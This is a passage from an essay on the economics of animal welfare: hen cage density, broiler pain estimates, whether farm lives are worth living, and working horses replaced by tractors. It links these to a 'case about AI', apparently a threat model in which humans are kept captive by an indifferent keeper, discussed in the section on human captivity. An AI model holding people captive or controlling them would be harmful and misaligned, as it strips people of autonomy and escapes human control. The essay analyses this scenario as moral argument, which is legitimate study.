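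A farmer with no concern for hens will still stop adding them to a cage well before production collapses, because lost eggs cost money. But the most profitable number of hens depends on the price of space relative to the price of a hen, so cheaper hens get less room. If a hen cost $9 instead of $18, the most profitable number in a $20 cage would be six instead of five.

The same example shows why a kind farmer has trouble in a competitive market. Say the cage costs $40 and competition has pushed the price of an egg down to 9.49 cents, the lowest cost anyone can achieve. A farmer who keeps four hens to a cage spends 10 cents on each egg and loses about $5.70 per cage every year, or $57,000 across 10,000 cages.

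Lusk and Norwood reach a similar result for a barn of fixed size. In their illustrative example, a hen is happiest with about 1,100 square centimetres of space and lays the most eggs, 350 a year, with about 970. These two figures are close, which fits the farmers' argument. But profit is highest with nearly two million hens in the barn, each laying only 108 eggs a year. The barn then produces 213 million eggs a year, compared with 117 million when each hen lays as many as she can.

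At the most profitable density, each hen would have about 160 square centimetres, roughly the area of a postcard and less than her body takes up. The figure is unrealistically low because Lusk and Norwood assumed that a hen costs just $1 a year. In their equations, the most profitable space per hen grows with the square root of her cost, so at $18 a year she would get about 690 square centimetres. That is much more realistic, but still well below what she needs for either her welfare or her laying.

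### Trials with more and fewer hens

Researchers have tested the effect of putting more hens in the same cage. The table shows two trials, one from South Dakota and one from Brazil. The laying rate is the number of eggs per hundred hens per day. The number of eggs per cage is that rate multiplied by the number of hens, ignoring deaths.

| Trial | Hens in the cage | Laying rate | Eggs per cage per day | Hens that died |
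|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, 1971 | 3 | 73.3 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| | 4 | 69.6 | 2.8 | 6.6% |
| | 5 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 6.0% |
| | 6 | 70.0 | 4.2 | 9.4% |
| Brazil, 2009 (hens aged 25–44 weeks) | 10 | 95.4 | 9.5 | 1.25% |
| | 12 | 94.2 | 11.3 | 1.05% |
| | 14 | 93.6 | 13.1 | 6% |

*Cage Density and Hen Laying Performance* (Carlson, Holmquist and Plumart, 1971) reports the South Dakota trial, which ran for sixteen weeks in cages 16 inches wide. Raising the number of hens per cage from three to six more than tripled the death rate but hardly changed how many eggs each surviving hen laid. The paper reported "no detrimental effects" from six hens "except for higher mortality". Hens kept three to a cage laid best and died least, but the paper recommended five because of feed and investment costs. This follows the reasoning of the cost-per-egg formula, by which three hens leave too much of an expensive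 cage empty.

In *Effect of Cage Density on the Performance*, Rios, Bertechini and colleagues (2009) followed Brazilian hens to 84 weeks of age, giving them 450, 375 or 321 square centimetres each. The most crowded hens laid only 2 to 3% fewer eggs each than the least crowded, so a cage of fourteen produced over a third more eggs than a cage of ten. Based on the figures for older hens, the fuller cage gives cheaper eggs whenever the cage costs more than about 1.2 times as much as one hen. This calculation leaves out deaths, which matter because the team replaced each dead hen with a spare, whereas a farmer would have lost her eggs. Rios and colleagues recommended 375 square centimetres for young hens and 450 for older ones, though they did not calculate costs.

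Some of the trials that Rios and colleagues review found that crowding had no effect on laying, while others found a drop, such as 2.1% when the space per hen fell from 406 to 316 square centimetres. *Effects on productivity and aggressive behavior of laying hens* (Cunningham and Gvaryahu, 1987) compared groups of five and seven hens in small cages of the same size. Hens in the groups of seven laid fewer eggs each and had poorer feathers, but were no more likely to die. Seven hens are 40% more than five, though, so the fuller cage would still produce more eggs in total if each hen laid only modestly fewer.

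*Effects of Cage Stocking Density on Feeding Behaviors of Group-Housed Laying Hens* (Cook and Xin, 2005) reports that American egg producers had settled on about 348 square centimetres per hen before guidelines in 2000 called for 432 to 490. In the Brazilian trial, deaths rose sharply when the space per hen fell from 375 to 321 square centimetres. The comparison is rough, because the breeds and buildings differed, but it suggests that producers had crowded hens about as tightly as they could without killing noticeably more of them.

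A hen's condition can also get worse without any loss of eggs. In a trial of larger, furnished cages described by Canadian Poultry Magazine, crowding did not affect the number of eggs, but the crowded hens had worse feathers and more foot damage. Similarly, according to *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, a broiler farmer's financial returns rise with stocking density even though more birds go lame or are bruised and scratched.

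### When kindness pays, and where it stops

Good treatment sometimes pays for itself. World Animal Protection's *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014), a set of teaching notes from a campaign group, gives several examples. When people handle them gently, animals grow faster and cows release their milk more readily. Healthier animals need fewer drugs and vet visits. Workers who load animals onto trucks without hitting them avoid bruised meat, which the slaughterhouse would cut away and not pay for.

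Most of these gains come from farms inside McInerney's curve, and there may be many such farms. Harvey and Hubbard observe that the farmers who most need training are often the least likely to seek it. A campaigner who persuades such a farmer to stop hitting pigs helps the pigs without making anyone worse off.

Suppose a vet's visit costs $200. The first visit each month saves $300 worth of milk, and a second would save another $120 worth. A farmer who cares only about money pays for the first visit but not the second, even if the second would spare several cows a painful infection. Lusk and Norwood argue more generally that whenever something costs money, whether it is space, feed, bedding, labour or medicine, the most profitable amount is less than the animal would choose.

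Breeding can improve the trade-off between profit and welfare, so that the same cage does less harm. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens together in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a group, so a hen that laid well by bullying her sisters gave her family no advantage. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was much better for the hens and presumably for profits.

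But hens that cope better with crowding also make crowding cheaper. In the invented example, suppose breeders produced a calmer hen that still laid 260 eggs with seven to a cage. At $40 a cage, seven hens would then give the cheapest egg, at 9.1 cents, so the farmer would have a reason to add the extra bird. Muir's results don't show that farmers did this, but we would expect it of farmers who considered only the lowest cost.

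### What better housing costs

William Matthews and Daniel Sumner, economists at the University of California, Davis, compared costs at a commercial farm that had battery cages, enriched cages and an aviary on the same site. The Poultry Site's *Effects of Housing System on the Costs of Commercial Egg Production* reports that a dozen eggs cost 13% more to produce in the enriched cages than in the battery cages, and 36% more in the aviary. Operating costs alone were 4% higher in the enriched cages and 23% higher in the aviary, according to Poultry World's *Cost differential between cage free laying systems*, so buildings and equipment must account for a good part of the difference.

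These figures fit McInerney's idea that the first improvements are the cheapest. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that the nest gained with the first 13% prevents more severe pain than the extra room gained with the rest.

One farm is a small sample, though, and UC Davis' *Examining The Effects Of Hen Housing* reports that its cage-free hens died at more than double the rate of the others. The farm's inexperience with aviaries may be one reason, according to WATTAgNet's *Cage free egg production more cost than benefits*. Dutch farmers had done better two decades earlier. Van Horne (1996), in *Production and economic results of commercial flocks with white layers*, compared 19 aviary flocks with 47 caged flocks and found that the aviary flocks had fewer deaths and their eggs cost just 8.2% more per kilogram.

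Even the American increase is small for the shopper. WATTAgNet puts it at 24 cents a dozen, or 2 cents an egg, so someone who ate an egg every day would pay about $7 more a year if shops passed on exactly that cost. The percentage increase is also smaller in the shop than on the farm. McInerney estimates that farm costs make up about a quarter of the average food price, so a 10% rise in farm costs would raise the shop price by 2.5%. For eggs the share is higher, but no more than half, so a 36% rise in farm costs would raise the shop price by at most 18%.

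### What shoppers and voters will pay

In 2008 more than 60% of Californian voters supported Proposition 2, which banned battery cages, although most Californians did not buy cage-free or organic eggs. Lusk and Norwood suggest a reason other than hypocrisy. One shopper's purchases make almost no difference to the number of hens in cages, so even people who care may leave it to others to pay, whereas a law makes everyone pay.

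Prices probably matter as well. Before the vote, cage-free and organic eggs often cost twice as much as ordinary ones, a premium far larger than the extra cost of producing them on the farm. Lusk and Norwood expected that premium to shrink once cage-free eggs became standard. A voter could therefore reasonably expect to pay less for better welfare through a ban than by buying the more expensive eggs. Knowledge also plays a part, since demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose during the months of publicity before the vote.

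People who answer surveys don't have to spend any money, and they usually say they would pay more than they actually do. In one survey, 591 British households said they would accept egg prices 30% higher, on average, to phase out cages. Two-thirds of British food shoppers say that welfare influences what they buy, according to the University of Reading's *Agrifood futures*.

Lusk and Norwood held a real-money auction in which people bid to have a group of animals moved to a better farm, rather than for pork or eggs. The median bid to move 1,000 sows and all their offspring from gestation crates to pasture was $1, or a tenth of a cent per sow, though a small minority bid very high. In related surveys in Sweden and Michigan, most people would pay about as much for higher-welfare meat as for a ban that applied to everyone, though about a fifth of the Michigan group valued the ban more. Lusk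 and Norwood conclude that relying on others to pay is less of a problem in practice than in theory, so the low bids may mean that most people don't care very much.

The $1 bid could still reflect a large total value, because many people can value the same sows. If ten million people each thought the move worth $1, together they would value it at $10,000 per sow, far more than it could cost. But if the same people would have offered little more for a million sows, the total would be only about $10 per sow. Harvey and Hubbard caution that a gap between votes and purchases does not by itself prove that the market has failed. They add that a ban achieves little if shoppers then buy cheap imports from countries without one.

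All of these figures measure what animal welfare is worth to people. Lusk and Norwood use a hypothetical version of the Californian vote to show how much the result depends on whether the animals' own welfare is counted. Suppose the ban costs people $75 million a year, the hens gain the equivalent of $100 million, and people get $25 million worth of satisfaction from knowing that the hens are better off. The ban then produces a net loss of $50 million a year if only people count, but a net gain of $50 million if the hens count too.

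## Whether farmed animals have lives worth living

Lusk and Norwood's calculation depends only on how much the hens gain. The result would be the same whether a ban on cages turned bad lives into good ones or terrible lives into bad ones. A comparison with extinction also depends on whether the animals' lives are better or worse than no life. If most farmed animals have lives worth living, factory farming is an example of bad treatment but not of a fate worse than extinction. If most do not, people create tens of billions of animals a year that it would be better not to create.

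### Where zero lies

Animal welfare science mostly ranks conditions. An inspector can say with confidence that one barn is better than another without knowing whether life in either is worth living. *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) gives the example of a scheme that grades welfare problems from A ("none") to E ("very severe") but doesn't specify how much worse E is than D. Other scales use numbers but don't mark the point at which life becomes worth living. For *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), 13 animal scientists scored welfare from 0 (extreme suffering) to 100 (the best welfare achievable), so a life only just worth living must fall somewhere in between.

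Economists sometimes get round the problem by choosing a zero. One index gives an animal 0 to 4 points for how badly its keeper violates each of the "Five Freedoms", a standard list that covers hunger, discomfort, pain and disease, fear, and the freedom to behave normally. Then:

welfare score = 1 − (total points ÷ 15)

An animal with no violations scores 1, and one with severe violations (3 points) of all five freedoms scores 0. Suppose a sow has very severe violations (4 points) of two freedoms and moderate violations (2 points) of the other three. Her total is 14 points, which gives a score of 0.07, so her life counts as barely worth living. If moderate violations of all five freedoms scored 0 instead, the same sow would score well below 0.

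Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, sets a less arbitrary zero by comparing an animal's experience with having no experience. A dog is better off anaesthetised during surgery, for example, because the pain it avoids is greater than any pleasure it misses. Yeates extends this to a whole life, which is worth living if the good experiences outweigh the bad and a "life worth avoiding" if the bad outweigh the good. This defines zero but doesn't provide a way to measure it, and Yeates thinks it almost impossible to tell exactly when good and bad experiences cancel out. Browning (2022), in *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare*, is more optimistic and argues that researchers can justifiably put animals' feelings on a scale with a true zero, though they would still have to find that zero for a hen.

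The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, tried to put the idea into policy in 2009. *Recent Reports and Comments* (2010), from the animal welfare charity UFAW, describes the council's three levels: a good life, a life worth living, and a life not worth living, in which the animal would be better off dead. The council wanted the middle level to become the legal minimum. It also required any suffering to be "necessary, proportionate and minimal", even if the animal's good experiences outweighed its bad ones.

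The council applied the scale cautiously in its examples. It judged that a broiler does not have a life worth living in the extreme case where it goes lame between its second and fourth week and gets worse until it dies because it can't reach food or water. The council also said that a barren battery cage could hardly provide a good life, but according to UFAW it made this point only about the top level of the scale, so a caged hen's life might still have counted as worth living.

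### Ratings of farm lives

In *Compassion by the Pound*, a book he wrote with Jayson Lusk, Bailey Norwood scored the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Knutsson (2013) reproduces the scores and an exchange with Norwood about them.

| Product | Animal raised for the product | Breeding animal |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | – |
| Pork from pigs with shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
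| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Cage-free eggs | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary pork | −2 | −7 |
| Eggs from caged hens | −8 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | – |

Norwood called the scores "little more than judgment calls". Slaughter hardly affected the scores because it takes up so little of an animal's life. The killing of male chicks lowered the egg scores, and Norwood said it would have done so even if the chicks had felt nothing, so those scores also include some moral disapproval. Crate-free production raised the breeding sow's score only from −7 to −5 and left her offspring's at −2.

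Norwood's score of 3 for the broiler is the most surprising, given how many broilers are lame. Others have rated broilers below zero on the same scale. In May 2024 Bruers surveyed 112 Flemish adults, who gave the broiler an average of about −3, weighted by each person's confidence. They rated their own past month at 2.6. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps to start new charities, gives broilers −6. Norwood had visited farms and slaughterhouses, and most of the Flemish adults probably had not, but this doesn't settle who is right. *Quality of life* points out that people judging an animal's life can reach "radically different conclusions" about when death would be kinder.

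Experts also disagree. Researchers in France described seven ways to raise a broiler, from the most intensive shed to a life that ends naturally at the age of six, and asked four groups whether each life was worth living. For each group, the table gives the first conditions, starting from the most intensive, in which at least half considered the life worth living.

| Group | Conditions | Share who agreed |
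|---|---|---|
| Experts in farm animals | Best of four intensive sheds | 63.2% |
| Students | Poorer of two free-range farms | 52.5% |
| Experts in animal ethics | Better of two free-range farms | 50% |
| Animal activists | Natural death at age six | 71.0% |

The farm-animal experts know the most about chickens, but many of them work for the industry. Students who often ate white meat were also more likely to think broilers' lives worth living, perhaps because the belief made them more comfortable with their diet. In the Flemish survey, by contrast, people with no involvement in animal welfare rated the broiler's life lower than people with some involvement did. Still, the French groups largely agreed about the worst conditions. Only 15.7% of the farm-animal experts thought a bird's life in the third most intensive shed worth living, and none of the ethics experts or activists did.

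### One broiler and several verdicts

Estimates of hours in pain seem to offer a firmer basis for judging whether a life is worth living than a single score does. Figures in the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* imply that an average fast-growing broiler spends about 330 hours in Hurtful pain, 50 hours in Disabling pain and 32 seconds in Excruciating pain. If the bird lives for 42 days and is awake 16 hours a day, it has about 670 waking hours, which leaves about 290 with nothing worse than minor discomfort.

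To turn these hours into a verdict, someone has to decide how bad each level of pain is compared with how good a good hour is. Suppose each of the 290 hours is worth 1 unit, which is generous because it treats them as hours of fully healthy life. Laura Duffy, formerly of Rethink Priorities, has suggested weights for the pains. On average, these make an hour of Hurtful pain about 0.16 times as bad as a healthy hour is good. If w is the weight for Disabling pain, then:

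balance = 290 − (330 × 0.16) − (50 × w) ≈ 237 − 50w

| Weight for Disabling pain (w) | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +137 | Worth living |
| 5 | −13 | Slightly bad |
| 10 | −263 | Bad |

Duffy's range for this weight is 2 to 10, and the verdict changes within that range. The weight given to Excruciating pain can also reverse the verdict. At about 100 times the weight of a healthy hour, which is close to Duffy's average, 32 seconds of Excruciating pain subtracts less than 1 unit from the bird's total. At 100,000 times, it subtracts about 890 units, more than everything good in the bird's life adds. A very high weight may be defensible, since Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* describes Excruciating pain as the point at which many people would rather end their lives than endure it.

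*Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?*, an online analysis from 2024, applies Duffy's weights and its author's own to several animals. The author's weights are 1 for Hurtful pain, 10 for Disabling pain and 100,000 for Excruciating pain. The figures below are averages per year of life, on a scale where 1 is an almost perfectly happy year.

| Animal | Author's weights | Duffy's weights |
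|---|---|---|
| Caged hen | −0.91 | −0.20 |
| Hen in an aviary | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Fast-growing broiler | −1.29 | −0.24 |
| Slower-growing broiler | +0.004 | −0.02 |
| Farmed shrimp killed in ice slurry | −4.40 | +0.04 |

Switching from one set of weights to the other changes the shrimp's life from by far the worst in the table to the only good one. Nearly all of that change must come from a few minutes of Excruciating pain, which one set weights about a thousand times as heavily as the other.

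The fast-growing broiler is below zero in both columns, although my generous version above could put it well above zero. The difference comes from how much value is assigned to pleasure. The analysis assumes that an hour without Hurtful or worse pain is as good as an hour of Hurtful pain is bad, so Duffy's low weight for Hurtful pain also makes pleasure worth little. This is why the slower-growing broiler does worse on Duffy's weights, even though those weights are lower. Nobody has measured how much pleasure a broiler gets from an ordinary hour. The Welfare Footprint Institute only recently began extending its method to good experiences, in *Beyond Suffering*.

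The estimates of hours in pain are also somewhat uncertain. IFLScience's *One dollar can save a chicken 100 hours of intense pain* reports that slower-growing breeds spare each bird 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. The totals can overstate the time an animal spends in pain when problems overlap, but they also leave out some harms, such as infections and skin sores. Counting the parents' pain makes chicken meat look worse. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that a breeding hen from a fast-growing strain spends at least 2,000 hours in Disabling pain from hunger. Shared among roughly 120 offspring, this adds about 17 hours for each broiler, which increases the broiler's own total by a third.

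The battery-caged hen is the strongest example of a life not worth living, because Norwood's score and both sets of pain weights put her below zero. The fast-growing broiler is probably below zero too, but this is less certain. Even assuming that farmed shrimps can feel agony, whether their lives are worth living depends almost entirely on how much weight a few minutes of it is given.

### The logic of the larder

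Some defenders of farming argue that animals gain from it because they would not otherwise exist. As Bramble (2016) notes in *The Case Against Meat*, the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen argued in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," because there would be no pigs if nobody ate pork.

In 1914 Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, mockingly called the argument that eating meat benefits farmed animals, because they would not otherwise exist, "the logic of the larder". Salt objected that it compares existence with non-existence as though both were conditions a pig could be in. A living pig can be well or badly off, but a pig that is never bred does not exist to be either, so breeding a pig does not benefit it and deciding not to breed one harms no pig.

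Bramble also argues that existence can't benefit an animal. To be better off in one situation than in another, an animal must have some level of welfare in both, and an animal that never exists has none. A farmer could reply that existence then can't harm an animal either. Bramble accepts this but distinguishes creating an animal from how the farmer treats it. Once a pig exists, the farmer can give it a better or a worse life, and giving it a worse one harms it.

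Bramble therefore claims that even a good free-range farm is very bad for its animals. Even if cows have grass, space and company, and the farmer kills them painlessly in their sleep while they are young, they lose the years they could have had. People commonly respond that cows have no plans for the future and so lose little. Bramble answers with the example of a dog called Gertie, who spends today exploring a new part of the park and meeting unfamiliar dogs. If she had died in her sleep last night, she would have missed something good, whether or not she had wanted to be alive today. Cows that live longer may similarly form new relationships and watch their calves grow up.

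Bramble also holds, more controversially, that only new kinds of pleasure make a life better, so a cow gains nothing from another year of identical grazing. The argument about early death does not need this claim, because if repeated pleasures also count, the cow loses even more by dying early. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, likewise argue that death harms an animal by taking away its future good experiences. FAWC's *Education communication and knowledge application in relation to farm animal welfare* presents this as an open dispute, since many people think that animals unable to imagine much of a future lose very little by dying.

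However, Bramble compares the cow's short life with a longer life for the same cow, not with the cow never existing. A life can be far worse than it should have been and still be worth living. The argument shows that good farms harm animals, which supports step 4 of the case about AI. It does not establish step 5, that the animals' lives are worse than never existing.

If, as Salt replies, nobody can be better off for having been born, then nobody can be worse off for it either, not even a hen in a cage. It still makes sense to say that her life contains more bad than good, or that dying today would be better for her than another year in the cage. But anyone who says that a world of caged hens is worse than a world without hens is comparing worlds, not claiming that any particular hen is worse off. The same is true of anyone who says that some human futures would be worse than extinction.

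### Humane farming or no farming

A modern version of the larder argument compares total animal welfare across possible futures. In *The moral limitations of in vitro meat*, Levinstein and Sandberg consider a future in which meat grown from cells replaces farming. They agree that this would be a great improvement on factory farms, where they think a significant percentage of animals have lives not worth living. But with nearly all farm animals gone, the total welfare of pigs, cows and chickens would be about zero. It would be far higher if farmers could instead give tens of billions of animals lives even slightly worth living.

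Sandberg's *The limits of the in vitro burger* uses rough numbers to compare cultured meat with humane farming. Suppose there are 50 billion chickens, each with a life worth −1. Replacing them with cultured meat makes the world 50 billion units better. Improving every chicken's life by one unit has the same effect, and improving it by two units doubles the gain. On this reckoning, cultured meat could be second best to humane farming.

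The arithmetic is right, but it depends on adding up welfare across animals and counting the creation of a happy animal as a gain. Anyone who accepts both may also have to prefer an enormous number of barely good lives to a smaller number of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Levinstein and Sandberg note that some theories avoid part of this by counting a life as worth creating only if its welfare is well above zero.

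The practical obstacle is at least as serious. The most profitable conditions for a hen are well short of the best ones, so humane farms on this scale would need laws or buyers willing to pay more. Other uses of the money and land could also do good. Levinstein and Sandberg concede that filling the land with people who had good lives might be better still, though filling it with wild animals might be worse, because their lives are often awful. They also accept that farming's environmental damage may be reason enough to prefer cultured meat. They support developing it, and say it may be the best long-term option if large-scale humane farming is not feasible.

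### What different moral theories conclude

Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so whether a hedonist thinks an animal's life is worth living depends on the weights used in the previous calculations. A hedonist will probably judge that a caged hen's life is worse than no life at all and that a beef cow's may be good. A hedonist who judges outcomes by their total welfare would welcome more beef cows and fewer caged hens.

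On preference views, a life goes well when the animal gets what it wants. The caged hen does badly here too, because she wants a nest almost every day and never gets one. It is harder to say whether this outweighs her satisfied wants, such as for food. Preference theorists also disagree about whether creating a new want and then satisfying it does any good. Sotala and Gloor mention a view called antifrustrationism, on which it does not. On that view, a life in which every want was satisfied would be only as good as no life, and any frustration would make it worse than no life.

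On rights views, farming can wrong an animal whether or not its life contains more good than bad. If a pig has a right not to be confined and killed for someone's profit, the farmer wrongs it even if it enjoys most of its days. It doesn't follow that the pig would be better off dead. On such a view, the farm can be a grave injustice without being a fate worse than extinction, and a painless end to farming could be right even if the animals' lives were pleasant.

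Suffering-focused views give extra weight to bad experiences or to the worst off. One version holds that no amount of pleasure, in the same life or in others, can make up for torture-level pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that a bird dying of ascites, a heart and lung disease of fast-growing broilers, endures nearly 40 minutes of Excruciating pain. On this view, the average of 32 seconds per broiler is misleading, because it could mean that about one bird in 75 suffers like this while the rest feel no Excruciating pain. Someone who holds this view would reject broiler farming on that ground alone.

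A more extreme version, with roots in Buddhist and Epicurean thought, treats happiness as only the absence of suffering. No farmed animal could then have a life better than nothing, but neither could any human who was ever thirsty or bored. Since this view would put almost every life below zero, it does little to show what is distinctive about life on a farm.

### From hens to humans

People can say what they think of their own lives, which removes some of the guesswork. The patients in the survey that Sotala and Gloor cite rated several conditions as worse than death, but people in poor conditions are often more content than others expect, and many people with severe disabilities report being satisfied with their lives. The point at which people consider life no better than death also seems to vary with circumstances. On a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, estimates put it at about 2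 in Britain but 0.5 in Ghana and Kenya, where average satisfaction is lower.

These reports may mean that people adapt and really do feel better, or that they learn to expect less. *Lives not worth living* very tentatively suggests that people may overrate the good moments and underrate the bad ones when they look back. Captives might also tell their keeper whatever seemed safest. But we would need strong evidence to overrule people who freely and consistently said they were glad to be alive. Captivity alone therefore doesn't show that a human life is worse than none.

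Levinstein and Sandberg imagine a farm whose owners give people generally happy lives and slaughter them after a few decades, without ever telling them. They agree that this would be terrible, partly because there are better ways to sustain a human population, but they think it would be better than extinction if those were the only two options. On their view, human captivity is worse than extinction only if the captives' lives are bad enough.

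Several things could make captivity worse for a human than for a chicken. A person can understand that the confinement is permanent, dread what is coming, and grieve for a child who will grow up in the same place. Captivity would cut short people's careers, friendships and projects, and many people value running their own lives even when someone else could run them more comfortably. It could also last eighty years, whereas a broiler chicken lives six weeks. Because people can plan, they might try to escape or refuse to work, which would give an indifferent keeper a reason to control them more tightly.

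Other differences favour humans. A person in pain may know that it will end soon, while a hen probably doesn't. People can comfort one another, tell jokes, worship, and find purpose in looking after their children. A farmer may not notice a hen's broken keel bone, but a human worker could report a broken rib, and a keeper who needed that worker would have a reason to treat it. Some captives could end their own lives if they found them unbearable, though a keeper who needed them would try to prevent it.

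People born in captivity would not remember freedom, and a keeper could breed them for useful traits. Later generations might mind captivity less than the first did, but they might also suffer more if those traits damaged their bodies, as happens with broiler chickens.

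## The working horse and its replacement by engines

Hens, sows, broilers and farmed salmon are still useful to the people who keep them, but the working horse lost most of its usefulness within about fifty years. Its history shows what can happen to animals kept for their work once a machine does that work more cheaply.

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a study of how the tractor spread. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left. The table combines their figures with animal counts from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

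| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 72% (1959) | 97% |

Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by the 1954 farm census, tractors outnumbered horses and mules by 4.69 million to 4.1 million. Cars and trucks also took over much of the hauling and travel that farmers had done with horses.

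Horses disappeared much faster from towns and other places off the farm, where their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925. Montreal's street railway had a thousand horses in 1889 and began switching to electricity in 1892, as Olson recounts in *The Urban Horse and the Shaping of Montreal, 1840–1914*. Yet 3,000 horses still delivered ice, bread and milk in the city in the 1940s.

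Earlier machines had made horses more useful. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that railways replaced horses on long routes but created so much traffic to and from stations that total demand for horses rose. People who predicted early in the railway age that horses would become obsolete were wrong for about a century.

### Hours, loads and injuries

Streetcar companies kept some of the best records of how horses worked. *Life of a Car Horse*, a Brooklyn Eagle article, quotes the horse buyer for Brooklyn's Atlantic Avenue Railroad. The company had about 1,600 horses, and each pulled a car about thirteen miles a day. Starting the car was the hardest part, and the horses' feet usually gave out first. A horse lasted about five years, up from four in earlier days, and the company then sold it to a dealer, who resold it to a farmer or pedlar. The company's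 buyer had an obvious interest in saying the horses were treated well, but he also gave a financial reason for treating them well, since each cost about $150.

London's North Metropolitan tramway company had 2,681 horses in 1886. Over six months, 57 died and the company discarded another 111, according to accounts reprinted in Worcester Journal's *Running London's tramway* (2016). If that half-year was typical, the company's horses lasted about eight years on average. London's bus horses worked three-hour shifts and lasted about five years, according to O'Brien's *In bygone days*. Each bus needed about eleven horses.

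Cab horses had harder lives. According to Gordon's *The Cab Horse*, a chapter of an 1893 book on London's horses, they covered more than 200 miles in a six-day week during the busy season. They pulled about half a ton, not counting passengers. Most lasted three years, though some broke down within one. Gordon once saw a thin mare pulling a wedding party of twelve up a hill so steep that the tram company would not run cars on it. Such loads were rare, but nobody limited the weight of luggage a cab could carry.

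Mines were more dangerous than streets. British mines began to use horses and ponies on a large scale after an 1842 law banned women, girls and boys under ten from working underground, so the animals partly replaced children, according to Horse Journals' *Pit Ponies*. In the year to June 1930, accidents killed 1,793 of these animals, including those put down afterwards, and injured another 6,116, the mines minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1930). The mines had 49,243 horses that June, so about one in 27 died from an accident that year and about one in eight suffered a recorded injury. The year before, accidents had killed more of them than disease and old age together.

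The mines were already replacing these animals. They had 73,024 ponies in 1913 and about 15,500 in 1952, according to Johnson's *Pit Ponies* (2006). New machines cut coal faster than horses could haul it away, so mine owners turned to locomotives and conveyor belts.

### What a horse cost and what it earned

A London cab horse cost £30 and sold for £9 after three years, a loss of £7 a year. If lighter work had made it last four years, the loss would have been £5.25 a year, a saving of 35 shillings. But cab owners charged drivers between 9 and 18 shillings a day for a horse and cab, so lighter work would have cost the owner more than it saved if it meant losing more than two to four days' hire a year.

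Owners had more to gain from making an expensive horse last. The finest carriage horses cost £120, Gordon writes in *The Jobmaster's Horse*. If such a horse lost the same share of its value, an extra year of service would save its owner £7 a year, four times as much. Carriage horses did travel much less than cab horses, about fourteen miles a day, five days a week. Gordon says this was because they had to go fast, so price was probably not the only reason.

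A horse's treatment also depended on who paid when it wore out. The Brooklyn streetcar horse cost about as much as the London cab horse but covered well under half the distance. This was partly because its car was heavier, but the streetcar company also bore the loss when a horse went lame. Most cab drivers hired someone else's horse by the day, and Gordon compares their attitude to that of someone renting a tricycle. Owners who drove their own cabs took better care of their animals.

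### When even a free horse costs too much

A horse is worth keeping for its work only if a year of that work is worth more than a year of feed and care. Once tractors are available, the horse's work is worth no more than the cost of doing the same job with a tractor. In the invented example below, a mule works 50 acres and costs $100 to feed and look after each year.

| Cost of tractor work per acre | Value of the mule's work | Left after feed and care |
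|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $150 | $50 |
| $2.40 | $120 | $20 |
| $2.00 | $100 | $0 |
| $1.50 | $75 | −$25 |

When tractor work costs $3 an acre, a farmer who expects ten years of work from the mule could pay up to $500 for it, ignoring interest. At $2.40 the mule is worth only $200, and at $2 it is worth nothing. Below $2, the farmer would lose money by using the mule even if it were free.

Csorba cites a 1943 study from the American South in which farmers who used tractors instead of mules saved up to 50% of their operating expenses per acre on certain jobs. But a farmer with little land might not have saved enough to pay for the tractor. Most studies found only small differences in cost between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode think this is because tractors pushed down the prices of horses and feed, which kept horses competitive for a while. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was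 worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

But most of the expense of keeping a working horse was feed, so cheaper horses could reduce it only slightly. In the London tramway accounts, food cost more than £30,000 over six months, shoeing cost £2,325, and the loss on dead and discarded horses was £5,586. Even free horses would have cut the total of these three costs by less than 15%.

Growing feed also took up land. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and in 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million. Lowenstein argues that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to give up that much land for them permanently.

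### Why the change took decades

Early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for moving between distant fields. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

Farmers also already owned their horses. Suppose the mule in the example costs $300 to raise. Breeders will stop raising mules once the price falls below $300, but a farmer who has one will keep using it until its work is worth less than its feed. Cheap horses from one region could also delay the switch to tractors in another. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part payment for tractors and shipped the horses to the South, where they helped keep animal power cheap.

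Farmers could feed a horse from their own crops but had to buy fuel for a tractor. Small farmers probably found it harder to borrow money for a tractor, and the Depression slowed sales everywhere. In the mountain states, nearly half of farms still had horses or mules in 1959, compared with 31% nationally, though ranching may explain the difference just as well as rough terrain does.

Some farmers didn't want to part with their horses. Many of the animals had little work left. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days.

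### Fewer births, then pet food

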